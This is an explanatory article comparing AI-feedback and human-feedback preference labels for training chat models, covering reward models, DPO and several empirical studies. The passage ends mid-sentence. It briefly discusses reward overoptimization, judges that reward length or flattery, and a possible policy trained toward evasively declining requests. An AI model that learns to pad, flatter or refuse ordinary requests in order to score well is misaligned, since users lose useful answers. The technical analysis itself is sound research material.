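# Label agreement and the quality of models trained on AI feedback

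## How preference labels train a model, and what agreement measures

Developers train most chat assistants partly on preference labels. Each label marks which of two responses to the same prompt is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people give these labels. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses the same procedure, except that another language model, called the *judge*, gives the labels. The model being trained is called the *policy*, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that turns a situation (here a prompt) into an action (here a response).

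Before relying on a judge, developers usually check how often its choices match those of human raters. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) found that PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, matched the human choice on 78% of pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. By an earlier estimate, two humans agree on 73–77% of such pairs, so by this measure the judge is about as good as a person. It is much less clear what a model trained on the judge's labels will be like, because the agreement rate doesn't show what kind of disagreements make up the other 22%. Most may be over pairs of nearly equal summaries, where either choice does little harm. Or the judge may have picked the longer summary in most of them, in which case the trained model will learn to pad.

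AI labels are now common, largely because they cost much less than human ones. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, current edition September 2026) calls RLAIF "a default method" in the literature on post-training, the stages of training after the initial learning from raw text. Lambert puts the price of a human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and that of a label from a frontier model at less than a cent. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), about a dozen language models labelled pairs using nearly the same written guideline as the human annotators, with up to eight worked examples attached. Companies still use human labels, and Lambert reports that they often regard their human data as a major technical advantage. He also warns that industrial practice is more opaque than the published recipes.

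### From example responses to a trained policy

Training begins with a model that has already learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) turns it into a model that answers prompts. A *teacher*, either a person or another language model, writes example responses, and developers adjust the policy's parameters θ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

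Here x is a prompt, y is the teacher's response, and π_θ is the probability the policy assigns to each token of that response, given the prompt and the preceding tokens. The loss falls as the teacher's response becomes more probable. All later training starts from the resulting model, and developers keep a frozen copy of it, π_ref, as a reference.

Next, developers sample two responses to each prompt, often both from the SFT model, and ask a rater which is better. Lee and colleagues asked their judge this in a prompt containing instructions, the Reddit post and two numbered summaries. They then took the probabilities that the judge gave to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescaled them to sum to one, producing a soft label such as 0.6 against 0.4. The order of the summaries affected the result. When the researchers swapped them, PaLM 2 Large picked the same position both times in 18% of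 pairs, and PaLM 2 Extra-Small, the smallest judge they tried, did so in 56%. They therefore queried the judge in both orders and averaged the answers.

The labels cover only a limited set of responses, and training needs a score for any response the policy might write. A *reward model* supplies it. This is usually a language model with a modified output layer that returns a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt and a response. The standard way to fit it rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons in which the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

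$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Developers choose the reward model's parameters φ so that the labels they have collected become as probable as possible, which means minimising

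$$\mathcal{L}_r(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\big],$$

where y_c is the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. A pair on which the chosen response is already one point ahead adds 0.31 to the loss. If it is one point behind, the pair adds 1.31 and pulls harder on the parameters. With soft labels, the loss counts both orderings, each weighted by the judge's probability for it. Lee and colleagues remark that one can view this step as distillation: the reward model becomes a compressed copy of the judge.

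In the last step the policy writes responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

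The second term is the *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero while the policy still behaves like the SFT model, and it grows as the policy comes to favour responses that the SFT model would hardly ever have written. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. Without a penalty, the policy can drift into text that scores highly but reads badly. KL divergence also measures *optimization pressure*, meaning how far training has moved the policy from its starting point towards high reward. Past some point, more pressure leads to *overoptimization*, in which the reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

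The objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in full:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

At the optimum, each response's probability is its probability before training multiplied by an exponential of its reward, then rescaled by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. With β at 0.1, a one-point lead in reward multiplies the odds of one response over another by about 22,000. Actual training runs move towards this optimum but stop short of it.

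Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same solution to do without a separate reward model. Solved for the reward, the equation gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). When this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, the Z(x) terms cancel, because both responses answer the same prompt. That leaves a loss on the policy alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta(x,y_c) - s_\theta(x,y_r)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

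Here s_θ is the change in a response's log-probability since the start of training.

Training on this loss increases the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's, compared with the model before training. As Lambert points out, DPO still learns a reward model implicitly, so mistakes in the labels also affect a policy trained this way.

Another shortcut is to let the judge score responses during training. Lee and colleagues had the judge rate each response from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of the ten possible scores, each weighted by the judge's probability of giving it, $\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid y, x)$, then rescaled to between −1 and 1. They wanted to avoid a problem they call staleness. In the usual pipeline, the reward model learns from responses that the policy wrote before training, and as the policy changes, its new responses look less like those.

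### Agreement rate, reward-model accuracy and win rate

Studies of AI feedback report three different numbers, and much confusion comes from reading one as a stand-in for another.

The *agreement rate* describes the judge. It is the share of response pairs on which the judge picks the response that the human rater picked. For N pairs, with the judge's choice $a_i$ and the human's choice $h_i$,

$$\text{agreement rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_i = h_i],$$

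where the bracket counts one for a match and zero otherwise. Lee and colleagues rounded each soft label to a plain choice before counting. A mistake at 0.51 therefore cost their judge as much as a mistake at 0.99, although the second does far more to mislead a reward model. The rate also depends on which pairs go into it. For summaries they kept only pairs on which the human rater had expressed high confidence, and a judge would probably do worse on closer calls.

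*Reward-model accuracy* is the share of held-out human-labelled pairs on which the reward model scores the human-preferred response higher. It is calculated like the agreement rate, with the reward model in place of the judge. The two can differ because fitting the reward model to the judge's labels can remove some of the judge's mistakes and add new ones.

The *win rate* measures the trained policy. An *evaluator*, either a person or another model, compares two policies' responses to the same prompts. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the evaluator prefers the first policy's response, and a rate of 50% means the evaluator finds the two policies equally good. For harmlessness, Lee and colleagues instead measured the share of responses that human evaluators considered harmless, because so many responses were equally safe that ranking them made little sense.

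In one of their experiments, the three measures did not rise together. Lee and colleagues labelled the same summarization data with two versions of the judge's prompt. The second prompt had a higher agreement rate than the first (78.0% against 76.1%), but its labels produced a less accurate reward model (74.2% against 77.9%). After reinforcement learning, human evaluators preferred the policy from the second prompt. The experiment compared only two policies, and they warn against drawing firm conclusions from it.

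This gap should not be surprising, because agreement rate and reward-model accuracy are averages over pairs sampled before the policy was trained. The win rate depends on responses that training has made common, some of which may have been very rare in the original sample. If 1% of the SFT model's responses open with a compliment to the user, only about 2% of random pairs contain exactly one such response, so even a judge that got all of those pairs wrong would lose at most two points of agreement. But if the reward model has learned from the judge to score complimentary responses half a point too high, the formula for the optimal policy, with β at 0.1, multiplies the odds of a compliment by about 148. If nothing else distinguishes these responses, their share rises from 1% to 60%.

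A judge's labels can also train a better policy than its agreement rate suggests. If a judge disagrees with the rater on a quarter of pairs, but only where the two responses are nearly equal in quality, evaluators may like a policy trained on its labels as much as one trained on the rater's, because the responses it wrongly preferred were only slightly worse.

Some of the gap may also arise because the people who label the pairs have different preferences from the people, or the model, used to compare the finished policies. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) avoids this problem by using a single large model, gpt-oss-120b, both to supply the labels for training the smaller judges and to evaluate the policies trained with those judges. However, "true quality" in such an experiment means quality as rated by gpt-oss-120b.

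### Kinds of error, and whether the criterion is the right one

Two judges with the same agreement rate can make different kinds of mistake. *Random errors* are label mistakes unrelated to any feature of the responses. Suppose that human raters would pick response 1 with probability p, and that the judge's labels match theirs except that a fraction ε of them, chosen blindly, come out reversed. The labels then favour response 1 with probability

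$$q = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\big(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big).$$

If ε is below one half, q is on the same side of 50% as p. Given enough pairs, the reward model learns score gaps that are too small but have the correct sign.

*Systematic errors* are mistakes that favour some feature of the responses, such as length or flattery. The judge in effect adds a bonus to every response with that feature, and the reward model learns the bonus too. More labels from the same judge only make the reward model's estimate of the bonus more precise.

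*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) lists three known biases of language models as judges: towards answers in a certain position, longer answers and their own outputs. Position bias is the mildest for training purposes. If developers shuffle the order of each pair, position is unrelated to what a response contains, so the resulting mistakes are random in the sense above. Shuffling doesn't reduce the other two biases, because length and authorship stay the same wherever the response appears. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are high in noise and low in bias, and that the reverse is true of AI labels. This is a practitioner's summary and will not hold for every judge or group of raters.

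All of this treats the human label as the standard, but that standard can be wrong. *Specification adequacy* is whether optimizing a criterion produces behaviour that the people it represents would endorse. A judge could match its raters on every pair and still provide an inadequate criterion. Lambert notes that RLHF uses what paid labellers prefer in a controlled setting as a proxy for what users want later. Raters who compare a complimentary response with a plain one may well prefer the compliment. They might still dislike an assistant that flatters everybody in every reply, but they can't express that by choosing between two single responses.

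Researchers disagree about what a judge's agreement rate shows about the policy trained on its labels. They hold three views, which are not mutually exclusive. The first is that much of the gain credited to AI feedback comes from using a judge more capable than the model that wrote the example responses for supervised fine-tuning, and that the gain would shrink if an equally capable model had written them. The second is that agreement rates understate the quality of AI labels, because many disagreements come from noise in the human labels or from random errors that a reward model averages out. The third is that agreement rates overstate the quality of AI labels, because training amplifies systematic errors that barely affect an average over pairs.

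## Models trained on AI labels compared with models trained on human labels

The most direct test of whether AI labels can replace human ones is to train two policies on the same response pairs, one with human labels and the other with an AI judge's labels, and then ask people which policy's responses they prefer. If they have no preference, the judge's disagreements with the human raters did little harm, whatever its agreement rate. Lee and colleagues ran this experiment on three tasks and also measured the labels and the reward models, so readers can see at which stage a difference appears or disappears.

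### Three tasks with human evaluators

The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a conversation, and giving harmless ones. OpenAI had already collected about 92,000 human comparisons of summaries, and Anthropic had collected more than 40,000 human comparisons of replies for helpfulness and at least another 40,000 for harmlessness. Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 Large label the same response pairs.

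All the policies and reward models started from PaLM 2 Extra-Small, a much smaller member of the same family. For summarization, the researchers first fine-tuned it on human-written summaries. For conversation, they used a version that could already follow instructions. These SFT models also served as the baseline. Apart from the labels, the RLHF and RLAIF runs were almost identical, though the two summarization reward models started from different checkpoints because each kind of label worked better with a different one. This choice changed accuracy by only about a point.

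Human evaluators then saw a prompt and ranked several policies' responses to it from best to worst, without ties. Three people rated each set, which gave about 18,000 ratings. Their agreement was between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale where 0 means complete disagreement and 1 means complete agreement. For harmlessness, the evaluators instead marked each response individually as harmful or harmless.

| Task | Measure | Uncorrected | Corrected for length |
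|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | RLAIF wins against SFT | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries | RLHF wins against SFT | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries | RLAIF wins against RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful replies | RLAIF wins against SFT | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful replies | RLHF wins against SFT | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful replies | RLAIF wins against RLHF | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless replies | Harmless responses, SFT | 64% | 64% |
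| Harmless replies | Harmless responses, RLHF | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless replies | Harmless responses, RLAIF | 88% | 91% |

On summaries and helpful replies, AI labels and human labels improved the policy by about the same amount, and evaluators who saw both policies' responses side by side split almost evenly. The uncorrected differences between RLAIF and RLHF on these tasks were not statistically significant. This doesn't show that the policies are equally good, since a test of this size could have missed a real difference of a few points. Still, the results were similar across both tasks and both ways of comparing the policies.

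Both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the baseline (164 and 161 characters on average, against 132), and length can affect how a reader judges quality. To correct for this, Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the evaluator's choice from the ratio of the two lengths, then used its prediction for outputs of equal length. By this estimate, length accounts for more than half of the lead over the baseline in summarization. RLAIF's win rate falls from 71% to 59%, and RLHF's from 73% to 61%. For helpful replies, length accounts for very little of the lead. The correction barely changes the comparison between RLAIF and RLHF. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method is rough, because it works only if the regression has captured how length affects preference.

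Harmlessness is the only task on which AI labels clearly did better, and this result is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that human labels set an upper limit on quality. The judge had picked the same response as the human rater on only 72.1% of the harmlessness pairs. If the judge had been wrong in every disagreement, one would expect the policy trained on its labels to be worse than the one trained on human labels, but it gave half as many harmful responses (12% against 24%). The crowdworkers' labels may have been poor on this task. Another possible explanation is that the judge favored evasive answers, which could have pushed the policy towards declining requests. The harmless rate does not measure usefulness, so a policy that declined every request would score close to 100%.

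Lee and colleagues also read the summaries to check whether policies with equal win rates had different faults. The RLHF policy sometimes made up details that the RLAIF policy did not, such as the age of the person who wrote the post. The RLAIF policy sometimes wrote run-on sentences, and it ended several summaries with "How do I get over this?" when the post had not asked that. The second habit seems to have come from training against a reward model. But annotators who compared 70 pairs of summaries for accuracy, coverage and coherence, without knowing which policy had written each summary, found no significant difference.

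### Where the three measures came apart

In several cases in this study, including the comparison of two judge prompts described earlier, agreement rate, reward-model accuracy and policy quality did not rise and fall together. The table below shows the figures, listed in each cell in the order given in the first column.

| What differed | Agreement with human raters | Reward-model accuracy | Human evaluators' verdict on the policies |
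|---|---|---|---|
| Human or AI labels, summaries | – / 78.0% | 79.3% / 74.2% | 50% / 50%, head to head |
| Human or AI labels, helpful replies | – / 69.1% | 76.0% / 67.8% | 48% / 52%, head to head |
| Human or AI labels, harmless replies | – / 72.1% | 72.1% / 69.7% | 76% / 88% harmless |
| Large or small judge, summaries | 78.0% / 62.7% | 74.2% / 66.4% | 71% / 68% wins against SFT |
| Detailed or basic prompt for the judge, summaries | 78.0% / 76.1% | 74.2% / 77.9% | 59% / 41%, head to head |

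The reward model trained on human labels was better at predicting held-out human labels on every task, but evaluators did not clearly prefer its policy on any of them. The accuracy gap was largest for helpful replies, at eight points, yet the policies tied on that task. Lee and colleagues point out that the accuracy test favours the reward model trained on human labels, because its training labels and the test labels come from the same dataset. Such a model can gain accuracy by learning the habits of those particular raters, which does not help when other people evaluate the policy.

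The small judge was PaLM 2 Extra-Small itself. It agreed with human raters on 62.7% of pairs, not much better than the 50% expected by chance, and its reward model was about eight points less accurate than the large judge's. The policy trained using its labels still beat the baseline 68% of the time. The difference from the large judge's 71% was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), and after the correction for length both policies had a win rate of 59%.

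Part of the reason may be that the labels reflect the judge's uncertainty. Averaging over the two orders turns the small judge's many position-biased answers into soft labels that are often close to 50–50. A soft label of 52% on the wrong response trains the reward model toward a score gap of only 0.08 in the wrong direction, and a reward model can recover from many errors of that size.

The comparison of prompts seems to show the opposite, since a difference of 1.9 points in agreement went with a 59–41 split when the two policies were compared directly (55–45 after the correction for length). Part of the contrast comes from the measure used, because two policies that both easily beat a weak baseline can look closer than they would in a direct comparison. Lee and colleagues also compared these two policies with the baseline, and the policies won 67% and 63% of the time. Here, agreement that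 was 1.9 points lower went with a win rate four points lower, while the small judge's agreement was 15.3 points below the large judge's and went with a win rate only three points lower, so no single ratio between agreement and policy quality fits both results.

These numbers come from a handful of policies, all trained from one small model from 2023. The agreement rates are based on three to four thousand pairs per task, so each has a sampling error of nearly one percentage point, and the difference between the two prompts may be partly due to chance. For summaries, Lee and colleagues measured agreement only on pairs with a confident human label but trained the reward models on the full set, so the difference between 78.0% and 74.2% can't be treated as a loss in training. The outcome measure also varied. The labels from the detailed prompt produced a policy that beat the baseline 71% of the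 time in the main comparison and 67% in the comparison of prompts.

The choice of checkpoint is a subtler problem. For each policy, the researchers took four versions that scored high rewards during training, asked a language model how often each one beat the baseline, read about a dozen responses themselves, and kept the version that did best. A language model had therefore helped select even the RLHF policy before any evaluator saw it. This step would also have removed versions damaged by overoptimization. The study shows that AI and human labels are about equally good when somebody checks the results and stops training in time, as a sensible developer would. It provides less evidence about what happens under heavy optimization without such a check.

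Lee and colleagues write that carefully trained human experts should remain the gold standard for labeling in medicine, law and employment.

They also found that policies can improve without a judge larger than the policy. In one experiment, PaLM 2 Extra-Small scored summaries directly during training instead of labelling pairs for a reward model. Evaluators preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 74% of the time, and to the policy trained on the same judge's pairwise labels 60% of the time. For helpful replies, the judge and the starting policy were the same checkpoint, and evaluators preferred the trained policy to the starting one in 66% of comparisons. This last result is evidence against the view that AI feedback works only by passing on a more capable model's abilities.

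### Much smaller judges

Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, used a much smaller judge, OPT-125M, which has 125 million parameters. They split Anthropic's dataset into two parts, trained the judge on the human labels of one part, and had it label the other. They then trained policies with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters on those labels, first by supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses and then by DPO. For comparison, they trained policies of the same sizes on the same pairs with the original human labels.

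Tao and Li's small judge picked the same response as the human raters on 60.6% of pairs. Policies trained on its labels still scored as high as or higher than those trained on human labels when rated by a large reward model. The same was true for summaries of Reddit posts and for policies built on Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma. When GPT-4 compared responses to 100 prompts, each of five policies had a win rate near 50% against policies trained on human labels. Judges with 1.3 billion and 8 billion parameters, trained in the same way, did about as well as the small one. Tao and Li also report that in some cases the small judge's labels trained a better policy than labels from GPT-4, which was given only a prompt.

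One of Tao and Li's own checks suggests that their outcome measure was not very sensitive to the labels, so this result may be weaker evidence against the agreement rate as a predictor than it seems. They trained one policy only on pairs where the judge had contradicted the human rater, so every label was wrong by the human standard. The reward model's average score for this policy was still 1.79 points above that of the model before any fine-tuning, about two thirds of the 2.61-point gain from training on all of the judge's labels.

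Tao and Li take this as evidence that the judge's disagreements were often reasonable, which would support the view that agreement rates understate label quality. But supervised fine-tuning may also explain the result. Their policies were first fine-tuned on the preferred responses, and a raw language model can learn what an assistant's answer looks like even from responses that human raters rejected. If most of the gain comes from that, human and AI labels will give similar results in this set-up almost regardless of their quality. The comparison by GPT-4 is also inconclusive, because with 100 prompts, a measured win rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 40% to 60%.

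A follow-up made better use of such a judge by taking its confidence into account. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained judges of at most about half a billion parameters on part of the human labels, then gave each new pair a weight in the policy's training loss:

$$C = 2\Big(\sigma(s_c - s_r) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big),$$

where s_c and s_r are the judge's scores for the response it chose and the one it rejected. A pair with equal scores gets a weight of zero and drops out. A one-point gap gives a weight of 0.46 and a three-point gap 0.91. With a judge trained on only 20% of the human labels, this method produced a better policy than ordinary DPO on all of them. Simply keeping the 30% of pairs on which the judge was most confident also beat the full set of human labels.

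Each result comes from a single training run scored by a reward model, so small differences are hard to trust. The comparison also changes both the source of the labels and their weighting, since only the AI labels carried weights. A developer could use the same judge to find the clear-cut pairs and then train on the human labels for those pairs. The result may therefore mostly reflect the benefit of ignoring close calls.

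In both studies, the judge had also learned its preferences from human labels on the same kind of data. This makes it a cheap way to extend a set of human labels. It differs from an off-the-shelf model such as PaLM 2 Large, which had seen none of the human labels and had to apply written instructions. A judge trained on human labels has probably learned the raters' systematic errors as well as their good judgment, and its rate of agreement with the raters can't reveal errors they share.

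### What the same money buys

All of these comparisons use equal numbers of AI and human labels. A developer paying for labels would want to compare what the same amount of money buys. Lee and colleagues estimated that a label for summaries cost about 6 cents from GPT-4, at the prices of the time, and 67 cents from a human annotation service.

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, fixed the budget instead of the number of examples. They trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) on helpfulness and on summarization, using supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses and then DPO. The training data was either human or synthetic and cost $100, $200, $300, $400 or $1,000. Because $1,000 buys so few human labels, they added a $13,000 budget for human data.

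Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, wrote all the text in the synthetic data, including the user's side of the conversations and two candidate responses to each. To vary the topics, it wrote each conversation or post in the role of a different invented person. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, then compared each pair 32 times in random order, and the majority vote became the label. These votes accounted for $1,053 of the $1,068 spent on the full helpfulness set. A synthetic pair cost about 1 cent for helpfulness and 2 cents for summarization. The researchers assumed a human-labelled pair cost $1.30, an estimate based on what Anthropic had paid crowdworkers for an earlier project. At these prices, $1,000 buys 769 human-labelled pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones for helpfulness.

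The evaluator, gpt-oss-20b, compared each policy's responses on 2,048 test prompts with reference responses that human raters had preferred. Two of the researchers labelled 50 such comparisons per task, and the evaluator agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other.

Synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget where both were tested. On helpfulness, the first few hundred dollars of synthetic data produced most of the improvement. Policies trained on HelpSteer3, a dataset of assistant responses that annotators compared under explicit guidelines, stayed close to the untrained model up to $1,000. At $13,000 they beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. On summarization, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama reached a win rate of 72% with synthetic data and 59% with $13,000 of human data. Small amounts of human data made Qwen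 worse. Its win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% with $300 of human data, and returned to 41% only with about 6,000 pairs, or $7,800.

Adding more synthetic data eventually made some models worse. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 budget, while the share of its responses that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the early plateau to data quality, since a single small generator and a single judge can supply only a limited amount of new information. The curve for human labels on HelpSteer3 was still rising at the largest budget. The study doesn't show that synthetic data would be better for a company that can afford tens of thousands of good human labels.

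The study is also weaker evidence about labels than its headline result suggests. The human and synthetic datasets differed in their prompts and responses as well as in who labelled them. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses makes this more serious, because the policy imitates text from Tulu 3 in one case and, for summaries, text from models of 2020 or earlier in the other. This is the situation that the stronger-teacher explanation describes. The researchers also did not measure how often Qwen's labels matched human ones. They report that its 32 votes usually agreed with one another (about 92% for helpfulness and 88% for summarization), but a judge can be consistently biased. The study does establish that, for a small model and a small budget, buying a synthetic dataset is better value.

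One result from Banerjee and colleagues bears on the practice of treating human labels as the standard. They also trained models on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which infers preferences from Reddit scores. A comment counts as preferred if it outscored an older comment on the same post. Policies trained on SHP performed worse than the untrained model in all three families, while training on HelpSteer3 steadily improved them. Restricting SHP to four question-and-answer forums, keeping only pairs with a large difference in score, and taking one pair per post did not close the gap.

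Reddit scores reflect humor and early visibility as well as helpfulness, and forum comments don't read like an assistant's replies, so both the labels and the responses may be to blame. Lee and colleagues also tried SHP and found that neither human nor AI labels gave a meaningful improvement once they corrected for length. The failure of the AI labels suggests that the responses are a large part of the problem. In any case, high agreement with SHP's labels would be weak evidence that a judge is good.

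### Mixing human and AI labels

Since the two kinds of label have different faults, it seems natural to combine them. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) offers a useful way to think about this. Let g be the probability that a human rater prefers the first response of a pair, and g̃ the probability that the judge does. The judge is biased wherever the two differ. Suppose now that a share λ of the labels comes from the judge and the rest from people, and that both label the same kind of pairs. With enough data, a flexible preference model that treats all the labels alike will learn

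$$(1-\lambda)\,g + \lambda\,\tilde{g}.$$

Adding AI labels to a small sample of human labels reduces the effect of chance, but it also shifts the training target towards the AI judge's preferences. The benefit is more likely to outweigh this bias when human labels are scarce and the bias is small.

Lee and colleagues trained a summarization reward model on human and AI labels together and saw no improvement over human labels alone. The resulting policy beat the baseline 71% of the time, against 74% for the policy trained with only human labels, and evaluators who compared the two directly had no clear preference. The human dataset was already large, so there was probably little noise left to remove. Lee and colleagues suggested either training on AI labels first and then collecting human labels on the improved policy's responses, or using far more AI labels than human ones.

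Banerjee and colleagues tried something close to the latter, spending between 95% and 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data and the rest on synthetic data. The 95% split pays for 9,500 human-labelled pairs, almost as many as the full budget would buy, plus some 64,000 synthetic pairs for helpfulness or 33,000 for summarization. On average, the mixtures did no better than the better single source, and usually did worse. For Llama on summarization, every mixture scored between 52% and 56%, below human data alone at 59% and far below synthetic data alone at 72%. Averaging two sets of preferences should give a score between those of the two sources, so something else must have gone wrong. The policies trained on mixed summaries also wrote the shortest responses (37 tokens on average, against 92 for synthetic data and 213 for human data), which suggests that the datasets' different styles interfered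 with each other.

A more successful mixture changed which responses the reward model was trained on. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) trained a preference model on half of the available human labels. They then sampled 64 responses to each new prompt from the SFT policy, used the preference model to pick the best and worst, and added that pair to the training data. A reward model trained on equal parts human and synthetic pairs improved the policy at least as much as doubling the human labels did. The researchers evaluated the policies with GPT-4 and a small model trained on held-out human labels.

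The method works because it avoids close calls. Suppose that the preference model's probability P is never more than ε away from the true human probability P*, and let b and w be the best and worst responses by its lights. For any other pair y and y′ in the sample,

$$P^*(b \succ w) \;\ge\; P(b \succ w) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; P(y \succ y') - \varepsilon \;\ge\; P^*(y \succ y') - 2\varepsilon.$$

If the sample contains a pair on which people would be certain, the label on b and w is right with probability at least 1 − 2ε. When Pace and colleagues instead sampled only two responses per prompt and labelled that pair, which is closer to ordinary AI labelling, the reward model got slightly worse.

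Their results for Reddit summaries are another case in which reward-model accuracy and the quality of the chosen responses moved in opposite directions. A reward model trained on only half of the human labels was 70.9% accurate, and its top choice out of 64 responses beat an ordinary SFT response 85.2% of the time. Adding pairs of the best response and a random one lowered accuracy to 69.5% but raised the win rate to 87.0%. When the researchers repeated the full method in several rounds, the gains in accuracy on human labels shrank while the chosen responses kept improving. Their explanation is that the human dataset contains responses the policy would hardly ever write, so judging those correctly does little to improve the policy, whereas the synthetic pairs are the policy's own responses.

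The guarantee depends on ε holding for every pair, including unusual ones, and that can't be established from an agreement rate. Picking the top response out of 64 also tends to select the rare responses that a preference model overrates. Pace and colleagues raise this risk and tested for a decline as the number of responses grew. They found none up to 64, though reinforcement learning can push a policy considerably further than that.

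## The view that the gains come from a stronger teacher

Developers often measure the benefit of AI feedback by comparing the finished policy with the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model it started from. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, argue that this comparison can credit the labels with a gain that has another cause. If a weak model wrote the example responses for SFT and a stronger model then labelled the preference pairs, the policy might have improved just as much had the stronger model written the examples instead. A good policy is then weak evidence of good labels, because the feedback may only have made up for poor examples.

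Open-source models at the time were commonly fine-tuned on responses from a weaker model than the one that labeled their preference data. Popular supervised fine-tuning (SFT) datasets such as ShareGPT, Alpaca and UltraChat contained responses from GPT-3.5, while newer preference datasets contained labels from GPT-4.

The argument is about gains over an SFT baseline. It can't explain why RLAIF and RLHF performed about equally well on two of the three tasks that Lee and colleagues studied, since both policies started from the same SFT model and so had the same teacher.

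### The experiment

Sharma and colleagues took about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, along with their GPT-3.5 responses. They also had early versions of GPT-4 and Claude answer the same prompts, which gave them three possible teachers. They trained models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek families.

In the SFT condition, a model learned from a teacher's responses to all the prompts. In the RLAIF condition, it learned from the teacher's responses to only 10% of them. GPT-4 or Claude then judged pairs of responses to the other 90%, and the researchers trained the model on those labels with DPO. Starting with so few examples probably did the RLAIF policies little harm, because Llama 7B improved only slightly when the researchers increased its SFT data from 10% to 100% of the prompts.

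They tested the policies on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. For each instruction, an evaluator compares the policy's response with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The evaluator was the same model as the judge and used the same prompt template.

With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, AI feedback raised win rates by more than ten percentage points, except for Llama 7B with GPT-4 as the judge, which gained much less. But SFT alone on the judge's responses matched or beat the RLAIF policy for every model. When the researchers also used the judge as the teacher for RLAIF, feedback added little or nothing beyond SFT on all the judge's responses. With Claude as both teacher and judge, Llama 7B did worse after RLAIF than after SFT alone.

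One might have expected DPO to do better than SFT, because DPO trains the policy towards the judge's preferences, which here were also the evaluator's. SFT only imitates responses, regardless of how the evaluator ranks them.

The result with the weak teacher is still evidence that the labels were informative, because labels unrelated to quality would be unlikely to add ten points. But the experiment casts doubt on whether labelling is the best use of a strong model, and whether the strong model's labels help a policy that has already learned from that model's responses.

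Sharma and colleagues also tuned SFT somewhat more than DPO. They tried three learning rates for SFT, but used a single learning rate and a single β for DPO on every model. DPO might have shown some of the missing gain with better settings.

### Labels mixed with demonstrations

In the usual pipeline, the SFT model writes both responses in a pair. Sharma and colleagues instead paired one response from the teacher with one from the SFT model, because this produced better policies. They wanted to test AI feedback under favourable conditions, but the choice makes it harder to tell what the labels contributed. When GPT-4 is both teacher and judge, it will presumably prefer its own response to a small model's in most pairs. The label then provides little information beyond which model wrote which response, and both SFT and DPO are ways of learning from the same GPT-4 responses.

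The two methods are closer than they look. The gradient of the DPO loss, which determines how each training step changes the policy, is

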